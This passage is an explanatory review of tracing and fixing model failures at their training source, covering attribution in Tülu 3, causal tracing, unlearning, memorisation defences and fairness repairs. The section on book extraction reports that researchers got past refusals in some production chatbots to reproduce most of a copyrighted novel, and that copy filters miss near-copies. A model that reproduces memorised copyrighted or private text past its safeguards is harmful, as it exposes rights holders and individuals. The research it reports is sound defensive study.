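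*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues found even less effect. For each of seven behaviours that Olmo 3 acquired in fine-tuning, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of documents that attribution ranked highest. For six of the seven, this worked no better than removing documents at random. They suggest that fine-tuning brought out these behaviours without teaching them, in which case the origin lay in an earlier training phase and the search covered the wrong data.

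By contrast, the scores do well when the cause is small and researchers have planted it. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted some training examples, for instance by swapping Italy for Canada. Retraining without the ten highest-scoring examples for each entity reduced false answers more than removing examples chosen by simpler methods.

Even when a trace is correct, deleting the examples it points to may not be the right repair. Epifano also describes preliminary work by Engels and Nanda on a version of Google's Gemini. For two of the three traits they studied, dropping the prompts linked to the trait had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing the answers with another model's removed the trait.

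### A false denial in Tülu 3

If a user asks the assistant Tülu 3 when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may reply that he did not invent it. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, and released all of its post-training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used that data to look for the causes of such mistakes in *Chunky Post-Training*.

Their tool, TURF, compares descriptions of text without using gradients. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each prompt in the fine-tuning data and ten of each response. TURF then groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning. When Tülu 3 gives a bad response, one model describes the response without knowing what is wrong with it, and another picks the descriptions that best account for the fault. TURF finds the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data that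 are most similar to these and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs among the prompts paired with them. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 had prompts with elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 per cent of those uses came from one set of coding exercises.

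Such counts are only correlations, so Murray and colleagues tested the false denials by retraining. The training data included about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these asked about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and were paired with answers that denied the premise. These examples made up fewer than 3 in every 10,000 fine-tuning examples, but they taught the model to deny real inventions too when a question had the same form.

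Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these denials and of new examples that answered questions about real inventions. Removing the denials made the mistake less common, and so did keeping them and adding the new examples. All the models still rejected over 90 per cent of the false inventions, so both repairs largely preserved the behaviour the developers wanted. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts lowered the rate of false denials further, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

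Changing the prompt also helped: Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when the researchers placed earlier exchanges before the question. Examples of correct answers worked best, but unrelated exchanges also helped, and even ten more denials of false inventions left the denial rate lower than with the question alone. Murray and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the habit only for short questions with nothing before them. In a separate test on Anthropic's Claude models, they added the system prompts (standing instructions) that Anthropic publishes for its products. This didn't require knowing where the misplaced behaviours came from, and it greatly reduced several kinds of them without eliminating them.

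The trace therefore found a real cause but left at least three workable repairs, two in the data and one in the product. It still helped with choosing which balancing examples to write, because a developer adding them has to know which kind of question triggers the mistake. This fits the weak form of the fix-at-source assumption.

Another of Tülu 3's habits had a much simpler cause. The model often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appeared with such problems in over 100,000 training examples. Models that Murray and colleagues trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, so the training data was the habit's only source.

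Later training did not reliably remove faults of this kind. One set of mathematics problems often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65 per cent of its answers used algebra software that Tülu 3 cannot run. Rewriting other problems in LaTeX made the model invent output from that software 50 per cent more often, and its accuracy fell. This behaviour persisted through a later training phase that rewarded correct mathematical answers. Other behaviours grew stronger or weaker in later phases with no clear pattern. The retraining tests covered only the demonstrations, so it is less certain how much each repair would achieve after full post-training.

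### Teaching a model to name its sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the trace into the model. The training data includes a second copy of each example, tagged with its source dataset. When a prompt contains a special marker, the model adds the tag to its answer. In tests with five datasets and two models of 8 billion parameters, the tag was correct for about 96 per cent of new questions.

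The score measures whether the model recognises which dataset a question came from. The model might have given the same answer without training on that dataset, so the score is weaker evidence about causes than it sounds. A separate small classifier scored about 98 per cent using only the text. In DebugLM's favour, the tags stayed accurate when Mo and colleagues turned open questions into multiple choice, where methods that compare the text of answers failed.

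A developer can act on the trace without removing the data, by adding a suspect dataset's tag to the prompt so that the model refuses questions that match it. The model refused nearly all the questions from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others. This repair is quick and needs no retraining, but it also blocks any good answers the model learned from that dataset. Here the trace does identify a repair, because Mo and colleagues trained the model to respond to the same tags that it reports.

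### Causal tracing

Other methods look for the cause inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates which of these representations carry a particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

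The researcher first runs the prompt normally and records every representation. In the example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then runs it again after adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001. On a third run the noise stays, but the researcher copies one representation from the normal run back into its place and lets the later layers finish. The tracing effect is the rise in the probability of the right answer:

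effect = p(answer | noisy subject, one representation restored) − p(answer | noisy subject)

Dividing the recovered probability by the total drop, here 0.922, gives the fraction recovered. If restoring one representation brought the probability back to 0.5, it would have recovered about 54 per cent of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating the procedure for every token and layer shows where the information is. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring only one often has a small effect.

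On average, the maps highlighted the early and middle layers, particularly components called MLPs. Meng and colleagues designed an editing method, ROME, that changes a fact by altering the weights of one MLP in those layers. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that the maps show where to repair a model.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues checked the maps one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J got right, then used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where the fact's tracing effect is largest.

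They found no such pattern. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, yet the edits still changed them.

One reason to be cautious is that ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. Tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, although much of the variance was still unexplained. They repeated the main comparison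 with another model, another set of facts and another way of locating them, and reached the same conclusion.

They then made the editing task as much like tracing as they could. In this version, called fact forcing, the noise stays on the subject and the edit has to make the model give the true answer anyway. Fact forcing has little practical use, but its input and goal are the same as in causal tracing. Here tracing helped predict whether an edit would succeed, though it explained only about 3 per cent of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained.

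Hase and colleagues conclude that where the model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, which tracing shows, is a separate matter from where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. Information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place may override what the model stored in another. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do credit tracing with showing what kind of component to edit and at which token, so it helped with the general design of ROME but not with individual facts.

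These results concern short factual statements in models of 6 billion parameters or fewer, and they measure success by the model's answers right after the edit. A developer deleting private information needs it to stay deleted when somebody tries to recover it, and where the edit is made might matter more for that.

### Whether location helps with unlearning

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that location can guide a repair if the trace finds the right components. Causal tracing finds those that most affect the output, but changing them might hide a fact from one kind of question while leaving it available to another. The paper instead looks for the layers where the model first looks the fact up, for example where its representation of an athlete comes to include the athlete's sport. On this view, tracing was a poor guide for Hase and colleagues partly because it found the wrong components.

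These ideas are hard to test because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. If unlearning fails at the traced location, either the trace was wrong or location does not matter. Checking one attribution method against another would show only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained two Olmo models further on details of invented people, such as email addresses and driving licence numbers. They set aside some of the models' weights, divided the people into six groups, and allowed each group's data to change only its own random 5 per cent of those weights.

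Boglioni and colleagues then tried to remove half of the groups with several unlearning methods, and measured how well the changes matched the right weights. A score of 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. The best of the existing methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It still suppressed email addresses in the smaller model almost as well as a simple method that was given the data's location. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that a method can change what a model outputs without changing the weights that store the information.

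The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the data. They briefly trained the models on details of other invented people, then asked up to 200 times for the email addresses that unlearning should have removed. The method that targeted the right weights leaked the fewest addresses, while two existing methods leaked many. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO prevented leaks just as well, and in one case an imprecise method leaked nothing. So targeting the right weights can make unlearning last longer, but it is not always necessary.

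Boglioni and colleagues had also made the problem easier than usual by keeping the data to be forgotten in different weights from the data to be kept, which ordinary training does not do. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested why this matters by changing only the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. With all three methods, models whose representations overlapped less could forget the chosen material with less damage to the rest. If harmful and useful knowledge share the same weights, even a perfect map of where each is stored does not give the developer a way to remove only one. This problem is likely to be worse for dangerous scientific knowledge than for one person's email address.

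Boglioni and colleagues accept that a dense network may not keep a memory in any one place. They suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data should confine it to chosen weights from the start. The developers would then know its location without having to trace it.

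## Memorised text

If a chatbot recites a page of a novel word for word, the model must have trained on that page or something very close to it, because a passage that long is very unlikely to turn up by chance. This origin looks clearer than that of any other failure, and inferring it doesn't require influence functions. Under the fix-at-source assumption, the remedy is simply to remove the text from the training data.

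Some memorised text needs no fixing. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, could complete many documents from its training data word for word, especially software licences and other boilerplate. Memorisation is a problem when the text contains private details or is copyrighted.

### Measuring recall

The usual test gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) counted a passage as extractable if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly when always choosing the most likely next token. They mainly used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset, the Pile.

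Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model could complete, so a doubling adds about 6. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33 per cent with 50 tokens of context to 65 per cent with 450 for the largest model. Passages that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract too. The sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so these percentages are far higher than the rate for ordinary training text. From a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1 per cent of the Pile.

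A model can complete some passages, such as a list of consecutive numbers, without having seen them. To check how often this happened, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so GPT-Neo had memorised most of the passages it completed.

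A test with short prompts can make a repair look better than it is, because a model may complete a passage only after a long quotation from the same source. Carlini and colleagues suggested that companies could reduce leaks by limiting prompt length, but that would rule out products into which people paste whole documents.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models regenerate passages from their training data. Models regenerated a passage with ten copies in the data about a thousand times as often as a passage with one copy. If the rate grows as the cube of the number of copies throughout that range, cutting ten copies to five would make models regenerate the passage about an eighth as often.

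### Deleting the duplicates

These results show that models rarely recite a passage that occurs only once in their pretraining text. The origin of recitation is therefore usually the repetition of a passage rather than its presence, so a developer can keep one copy and delete the rest.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built tools for removing duplicate text from training data. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, they found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times. Over 1 per cent of what models wrote without a prompt was an exact copy of training text. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Deduplication is now routine, and it removed most of the documents that the Olmo 3 team discarded.

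This is good evidence for the weak form of the fix-at-source assumption, because knowing that repetition was the cause led directly to the repair. Carlini and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Lee and colleagues had trained. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, deleting exact repeats lowered recall from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. However, deduplication did not help with passages that occurred more than about a hundred times, which are the ones a model is most likely to memorise. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the tools missed some copies, since no single definition of a duplicate covers every version of a text.

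### Skipping tokens during training

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* that "it is best to stop memorization at the source". Their fix leaves the text in the data and changes the training objective. Both the data and the objective fit the working definition of an origin, because the model would not recite a passage if the text were absent or if the objective did not reward predicting every token of it. "The source" can therefore mean either one, even in this simple case.

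Ordinary pretraining averages the loss over every token. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 1 if token xᵢ counts toward the loss and 0 if training skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Training skips 1/k of the tokens, so k = 4 skips a quarter. The model still uses a skipped token as input when predicting later tokens, but it is never trained to predict the skipped token. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

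The model will guess many of the skipped tokens correctly, so the protection depends on the length of the text. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that predicts each memorised token with 99.9 per cent probability recites 256 tokens perfectly 77 per cent of the time. If training skips a third of the tokens and the model guesses each of those correctly with 95 per cent probability, the figure drops to 1 per cent for 256 tokens but is still 75 per cent for 16. The method should therefore protect a chapter much better than a postal address.

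Training also has to skip the same tokens in every copy, or the model will learn from one copy what another leaves out. Hans and colleagues solve this with a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. For each token, they hash the 13 tokens before it and skip the token if the result falls in the lowest 1/k of the range. If two web pages carry the same article under different headlines, training then skips the same tokens in both copies, apart from the first few words.

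In the harshest test, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, a much larger training set included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. With the goldfish loss and k at 3 or 4, the model's continuations of these passages were mostly no closer to the original than those of a model that had never seen them.

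The goldfish loss also works on larger models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), after 128 exposures to a text, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages (1 means a perfect copy), while models trained with the loss stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used the loss to train models of 70 and 405 billion parameters further on Wikipedia articles, and exact recall fell to about the level for articles left out of this further training. Recall still rose slightly in the largest model, probably because it had already memorised the skipped tokens during its original pretraining, which a later change to the objective can't undo.

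The goldfish loss barely changed benchmark scores, but it does require more computing time. With k at 4, a model needs 26.7 billion tokens to get as much training as an ordinary model gets from 20 billion. The loss also doesn't prevent membership inference attacks, in which someone who already has a document tries to tell whether the model trained on it. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only one unseen document in a thousand, the better of two attacks still identified more than 60 per cent of the training documents. Hans and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the goldfish loss to hide what a model was trained on.

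### Blocking copies at decoding

A developer who can't afford to retrain a finished model can still try to stop it from outputting memorised text. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot has a setting that blocks suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a stricter version for open models, called MemFree. Before the model outputs a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a listed run of ten tokens from the training data. If it would, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and picks another.

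Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token is difficult, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an entry but occasionally gives a false match. They also included only sequences that occur repeatedly, which kept the table for the 800-gigabyte Pile to 1.6 gigabytes.

MemFree completely prevents exact copying of listed text, because it blocks every listed run. It also made the output less similar to the original overall. But some near-copies still got through, in which the models misspelt a word, changed a capital letter or replaced "and" with "&", then continued with the original text. A model running under MemFree has still memorised the right token and often ranks a trivial variant of it second, whereas a model trained with the goldfish loss has to predict the token at each gap without having memorised it.

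Copilot's filter had the same weakness. It let through memorised code with different spacing or small errors, sometimes when nobody was trying to evade it. Ippolito and colleagues also looked at models with no protection, and found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted close matches as well as exact ones. They chose the cut-off for a close match by looking at examples, and warn that it probably includes some passages it shouldn't and misses others.

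### How much of a book comes out

Companies that serve models through their own products can add refusals and output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such products in August and September 2025 and measured the share of a book that a model reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. The table shows the largest share of the first Harry Potter novel that they extracted from each model.

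| Model | Share of the novel reproduced | Did they have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Harry Potter was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts produced 10 per cent of the book or less, though Claude reproduced two books almost in full. They used different settings for each of the four models, all of which are now old, and warn against using the figures to rank them.

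The low figure for GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret. The model began refusing again at the end of the first chapter, so its safeguards partly explain the figure. But it may also have memorised less of the book, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. The evidence on safeguards is clear only for the products that reproduced most of the novel. Their models had memorised the text, and the safeguards did not stop them from outputting it.

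Open models do not have even this barrier, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the filters. Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their books because Cooper and colleagues had shown in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised them heavily. It could reproduce some whole books almost word for word. For open models, the repair therefore has to happen before release, in the data or the training.

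### Retraining without the text

The most direct test of the assumption that a failure should be fixed at its source is to remove the memorised text from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The models had memorised between about 77,000 and 176,000 of these 50-token sequences, depending on their size. They deleted every exact occurrence of the memorised sequences from the data and retrained the models.

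The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences.

Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text resembling a random sample of these sequences, and for each one they found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Many of the sequences came from templates. One genealogy site, for example, used the same paragraph for every surname and changed only the name. If the paragraph for one surname is deleted, the model can still learn the wording from the others and fill in the name from the prompt.

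A stricter filter catches more of these. Liu and colleagues also tried deleting any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence. This left only about 1 per cent of the sequences, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having memorised anything. It also deleted about 31 per cent of the training data, compared with 0.05 per cent for the exact filter. An intermediate filter that matched ten tokens deleted under 2 per cent.

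The exact filter failed because the trace was too narrow. A model could recite four in ten of the sequences without having trained on the exact text. Their origin was a family of similar texts, any one of which was enough. Memorised text therefore often fails the condition that no other route leads to the same failure. A famous novel probably reaches a model by even more routes than a web template, since readers quote it and pirates copy it, so removing the publisher's edition may do little to stop the model reciting it.

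Near-duplicates can also defeat the goldfish loss. Liu and colleagues deliberately built a dataset of many damaged versions of a single text, replacing different tokens at random in each one, and fine-tuned models on it. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to recite the undamaged text when half of the original tokens were missing from each version. The hash function in the goldfish loss protects against copies that are identical around each skipped token, but it protects less against copies with scattered differences, because a changed word alters which of the next 13 tokens training skips.

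### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Even completely removing some memorised text can affect the text that remains. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found such an effect in image classifiers. They measured how vulnerable each of 50,000 training pictures was to membership inference, removed the 5,000 most vulnerable and retrained. At a very strict threshold, the attack originally identified 1.5 per cent of the training pictures, or 0.1 per cent when the 5,000 were left out of the count. The researchers therefore expected a rate of 0.1 per cent after retraining, but it was 0.6 per cent because other pictures had become vulnerable.

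Removing 5,000 pictures at random did not have this effect, and neither duplicates nor measurement noise explained it. The most likely explanation is that vulnerable examples are the unusual ones, and that removing the most unusual makes others stand out more.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same pattern in a language model. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia passages, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the passages. They then deleted the addresses that the model revealed and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on the remaining data. The new model revealed addresses that the first one had not, and it took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more. Repeating the training without deleting anything revealed fewer new addresses, so chance differences between training runs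 do not explain the result. The newly exposed addresses had already been easier for the first model to predict than the ones that were never revealed.

Adding data can also expose addresses that were already in the training data. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283, including more of the original ones. In a related experiment, they found 177 addresses that became extractable only after further training on other text. When they repeated that further training without any text containing the names in those addresses, only 10 of the 177 became extractable.

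Tracing worked in that last experiment, since removing the suspected cause removed nearly all the leaks. But a person's address leaked partly because of text about other people with similar names. The person would not have looked there for the cause, and has no right to have that text deleted. Deduplication would not have helped either, because each address occurred only once.

### Untraining and unlearning

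Whether a removal counts as successful depends on its goal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that researchers use "unlearning" for two goals. Untraining means undoing the influence of particular examples. The ideal result is the model that a developer would get by training on the same data without those examples. Unlearning, in their sense, means removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the listed examples are only a sample. The ideal result is the model that the developer would get by training without any example of that concept or behaviour, including examples that nobody has listed.

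Suppose 40 news articles in the training data describe a man's arrest, and he has one of them deleted. Untraining that article may require no change to the model, because the model learns the same facts from the other 39. Untraining can therefore succeed even if the model still answers questions about the arrest. Unlearning the arrest would require removing what the model learned about it from all 40 articles. A method designed for one goal can fail badly at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which untraining methods worked when researchers had identified all the corrupted examples and failed completely when they had found only some.

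Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, make a similar distinction but use the terms differently. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and to use names such as suppression, editing or refusal for the rest. They object that many tests count a model as having forgotten something whenever it fails to give the old answer. A model that refuses every question would pass these tests, though it would behave nothing like a model that had never seen the data.

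Because of this distinction, a deletion request and a copyright complaint may need different repairs. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. If that right extends to a trained model, it calls for untraining. A deployment filter does not achieve untraining because it leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining without the person's records does achieve it, even if the model can still infer some of the same facts from other sources. Retraining may also expose somebody else's address, as Borkar and colleagues found, but the definition of untraining does not count that as a failure.

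A publisher who complains that a chatbot recites its book wants the recitation to stop. Making the model unlearn the publisher's own file might not stop it if the model also learned the book from other copies. Liu and colleagues' experiment led them to warn that unlearning alone may not prevent a model from generating a particular text, even when the unlearning is done by full retraining. An output filter that also catches near-copies might satisfy the publisher better, although it removes nothing from the model.

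| Repair | Does the text still influence the model? | What can still come out? |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Yes, through the copy that remains | Text with many near-copies |
| Retraining without the exact text | Only through similar texts | About 40% of memorised sequences in the test by Liu and colleagues |
| Goldfish loss | Yes | Short runs, and text with near-copies |
| Blocking at decoding | Yes | Near-copies |
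| Refusals and output filters | Yes | Anything that users can get past them |

Whether an output filter is enough also depends on the law. Ahmed and colleagues report that, at the time of writing, US courts had decided two cases about training on copyrighted books. Both courts found that such training can be fair use, with limitations, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the output. But in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court ruled that memorised text inside the model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal. If the ruling stands, the developer would have to change the data or the training, not just block the output.

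Some owners may object to any use of their work, whether or not the model recites it. Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a model trained without permission on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Stopping the model from repeating the solutions would be easy, but the model might keep the skill it gained from them. Retraining without the solutions would remove the skill only if the rest of the data did not also teach it.

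## Unequal treatment of groups

It is rarely as easy to trace why a model treats two groups of people differently as it is to trace a recited page of a novel. The cause may be the number of people from each group in the data, the labels in their records, or associations the model learned in pretraining. A gap can also appear without any of these faults, because one group is harder to predict than the other.

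Researchers have tried repairs at every stage, and the results differ among classifiers for tabular data, language models fine-tuned for a single task, and models adapted by prompting.

### Repairs before, during and after training

Many lenders, hospitals and employers use classifiers on tables in which each row describes a person and each column records a fact such as age or income. The classifier gives each person a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Even an accurate classifier usually makes mistakes at different rates for different groups.

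Preprocessing repairs change the data before training, for instance by removing the statistical link between race and the other columns. In-processing repairs change the training objective to penalize unequal error rates as well as mistakes. Post-processing repairs change only the trained classifier's decisions, usually by giving each group its own threshold.

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.5. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants who would repay and 100 who would default.

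| Group and threshold | Approved, of 100 who would repay | Approved, of 100 who would default |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| B, 0.5 | 60 | 5 |
| B, 0.4 | 75 | 25 |

With the same threshold for everyone, people who would repay are less likely to get a loan if they belong to group B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 makes both error rates the same in the two groups, which researchers call equalised odds. But the lender then approves 15 more people who will repay and 20 more who will default, so the share of correct decisions in group B drops from 77.5 to 75 per cent.

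Real scores rarely fit this pattern, and exact equality can force the lender to decide some cases at random, so developers may tolerate a small gap. They compare the groups' approval rates twice, once among people who would repay and once among people who would default, and take the larger difference as the gap. In the example, a single threshold produces a gap of 20 percentage points.

Moritz Hardt and two colleagues proposed this use of thresholds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued that the comparisons were unfair. Researchers usually required the thresholds to produce exact equality between groups but allowed their own methods a gap. The methods also started from classifiers of different quality. To correct for this difference in quality, Cruz and Hardt took each classifier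 trained to be fair and chose new thresholds for accuracy alone. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good the underlying scores are.

They trained 1,000 classifiers on each of five sets of US census data to predict outcomes such as income, employment and commuting time, and compared error rates across four racial groups. Further tests brought the total to 11,000 classifiers. For each dataset, they picked the classifier with the most accurate unprocessed scores and adjusted its threshold for each group. At every size of gap in error rates between groups, the adjusted classifier was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of statistical error. The preprocessing methods did poorly, and one of them lost a lot of accuracy in achieving fairness.

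This counts against the strong form of the fix-at-source assumption, because the best repair was made at the last stage and didn't require knowing why the error rates differed. The earlier stages still matter, though. On three of the five census sets, the most accurate scores came from a classifier trained with a fairness method, possibly because some of these methods use much more computing time. Thresholds work better when the scores are more accurate. The experiment also didn't test collecting new information about a group that the classifier predicts badly, which might narrow the gap with less loss of accuracy.

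Theory also suggests that adjusting thresholds should work well here. If the scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting the thresholds gives decisions close to the best possible fair ones. Scores on census tables are probably that good already. This may not hold for text or images, which Cruz and Hardt did not test.

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, 2022) reports a test of nine repairs and 50 combinations of them on four tabular datasets. Combining repairs generally made decisions fairer but less accurate. Adding another repair did not always help, and some repairs produced more errors for the group that had been better off.

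To use group thresholds, a decision-maker has to know each person's group and treat the same score differently because of it. A lender that doesn't record race, or isn't allowed to use it, can't do this. Repairs to the data or the objective generally need group information only during training.

### Labels that are wrong for one group

All of these comparisons treat the recorded outcomes as true. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy et al., 2022) gives the example of a hospital that selects patients for a treatment. The hospital has no record of who needs the treatment, so it uses past healthcare costs instead. People with less access to care have lower costs than equally ill people with more access. A classifier whose error rates on this cost data are equal across groups can therefore pass over sicker patients from a group with poor access.

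Suppose 100 patients in each group need the treatment, but the records show a need for all 100 in group A and only 50 in group B. The classifier selects 80 per cent of the patients whose records show a need and 10 per cent of everyone else, in both groups. Measured against the records, it satisfies equalised odds, but it selects 80 of the 100 patients who need treatment in group A and 45 of the 100 in group B.

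The hospital cannot discover this fault by trying repairs, whether before, during or after training, if it judges them against the same records. For the same reason, the imagined developer with the biased résumé scores could not learn what was wrong from the scores themselves. The hospital needs evidence from outside the records, such as medical examinations of a sample of patients.

Akpinar and colleagues built a simulator that starts with artificial data whose true labels are known. It damages the training data in a chosen way, applies a repair and compares the result with the truth. In one demonstration, when they scored a preprocessing repair against the damaged data, it seemed to help more as the damage increased, but it barely helped when they scored it against the true labels.

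They also used the simulator to check a theorem by Blum and Stangl. Suppose the training data is missing many members of a minority group who had good outcomes. Under certain assumptions, including that good outcomes are really equally common in both groups, training with an equalised-odds constraint can still recover the best classifier. The constrained classifier agreed with the best one on 98 per cent of test cases when trained on 30,000 examples, and on 84 per cent when trained on 300. With 300 examples, a classifier trained without the constraint was often closer to the best one if few people were missing.

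Setting group thresholds after training worked about as well as the equalised-odds constraint. But if good outcomes really are more common in one group, or if the labels contain more errors for one group, the constraint cannot recover the best classifier, because that classifier does not satisfy equalised odds. In these simulations, the kind of fault in the data mattered more than whether the repair came during or after training. This supports the weak form of the fix-at-source assumption if "origin" means the specific fault and not just the data stage.

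### Debiasing a model before fine-tuning

Developers often take a language model that someone else pretrained and fine-tune it on separate labelled data. This makes the origin of a group disparity in the finished classifier harder to find, because the disparity could come from the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, social biases from pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on the later task. If so, repairing one pretrained model could protect every model built on it.

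Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it for two tasks. The first was to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Although the pronouns had been removed, the classifier recognised surgeons less often when the original biography had used "she". The second was to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. There, the classifier too often flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, such as those containing the word "gay".

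For the occupation task, the researchers first measured how strongly the pretrained model linked "he" or "she" to each of 28 occupations. They then weakened these links by subtracting the part of each word's representation that encodes gender. This worked on the pretrained model, but after fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even when the subtraction was fifty times the standard strength, the disparities across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original ones, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together. Skipping pretraining gave a correlation of 0.93.

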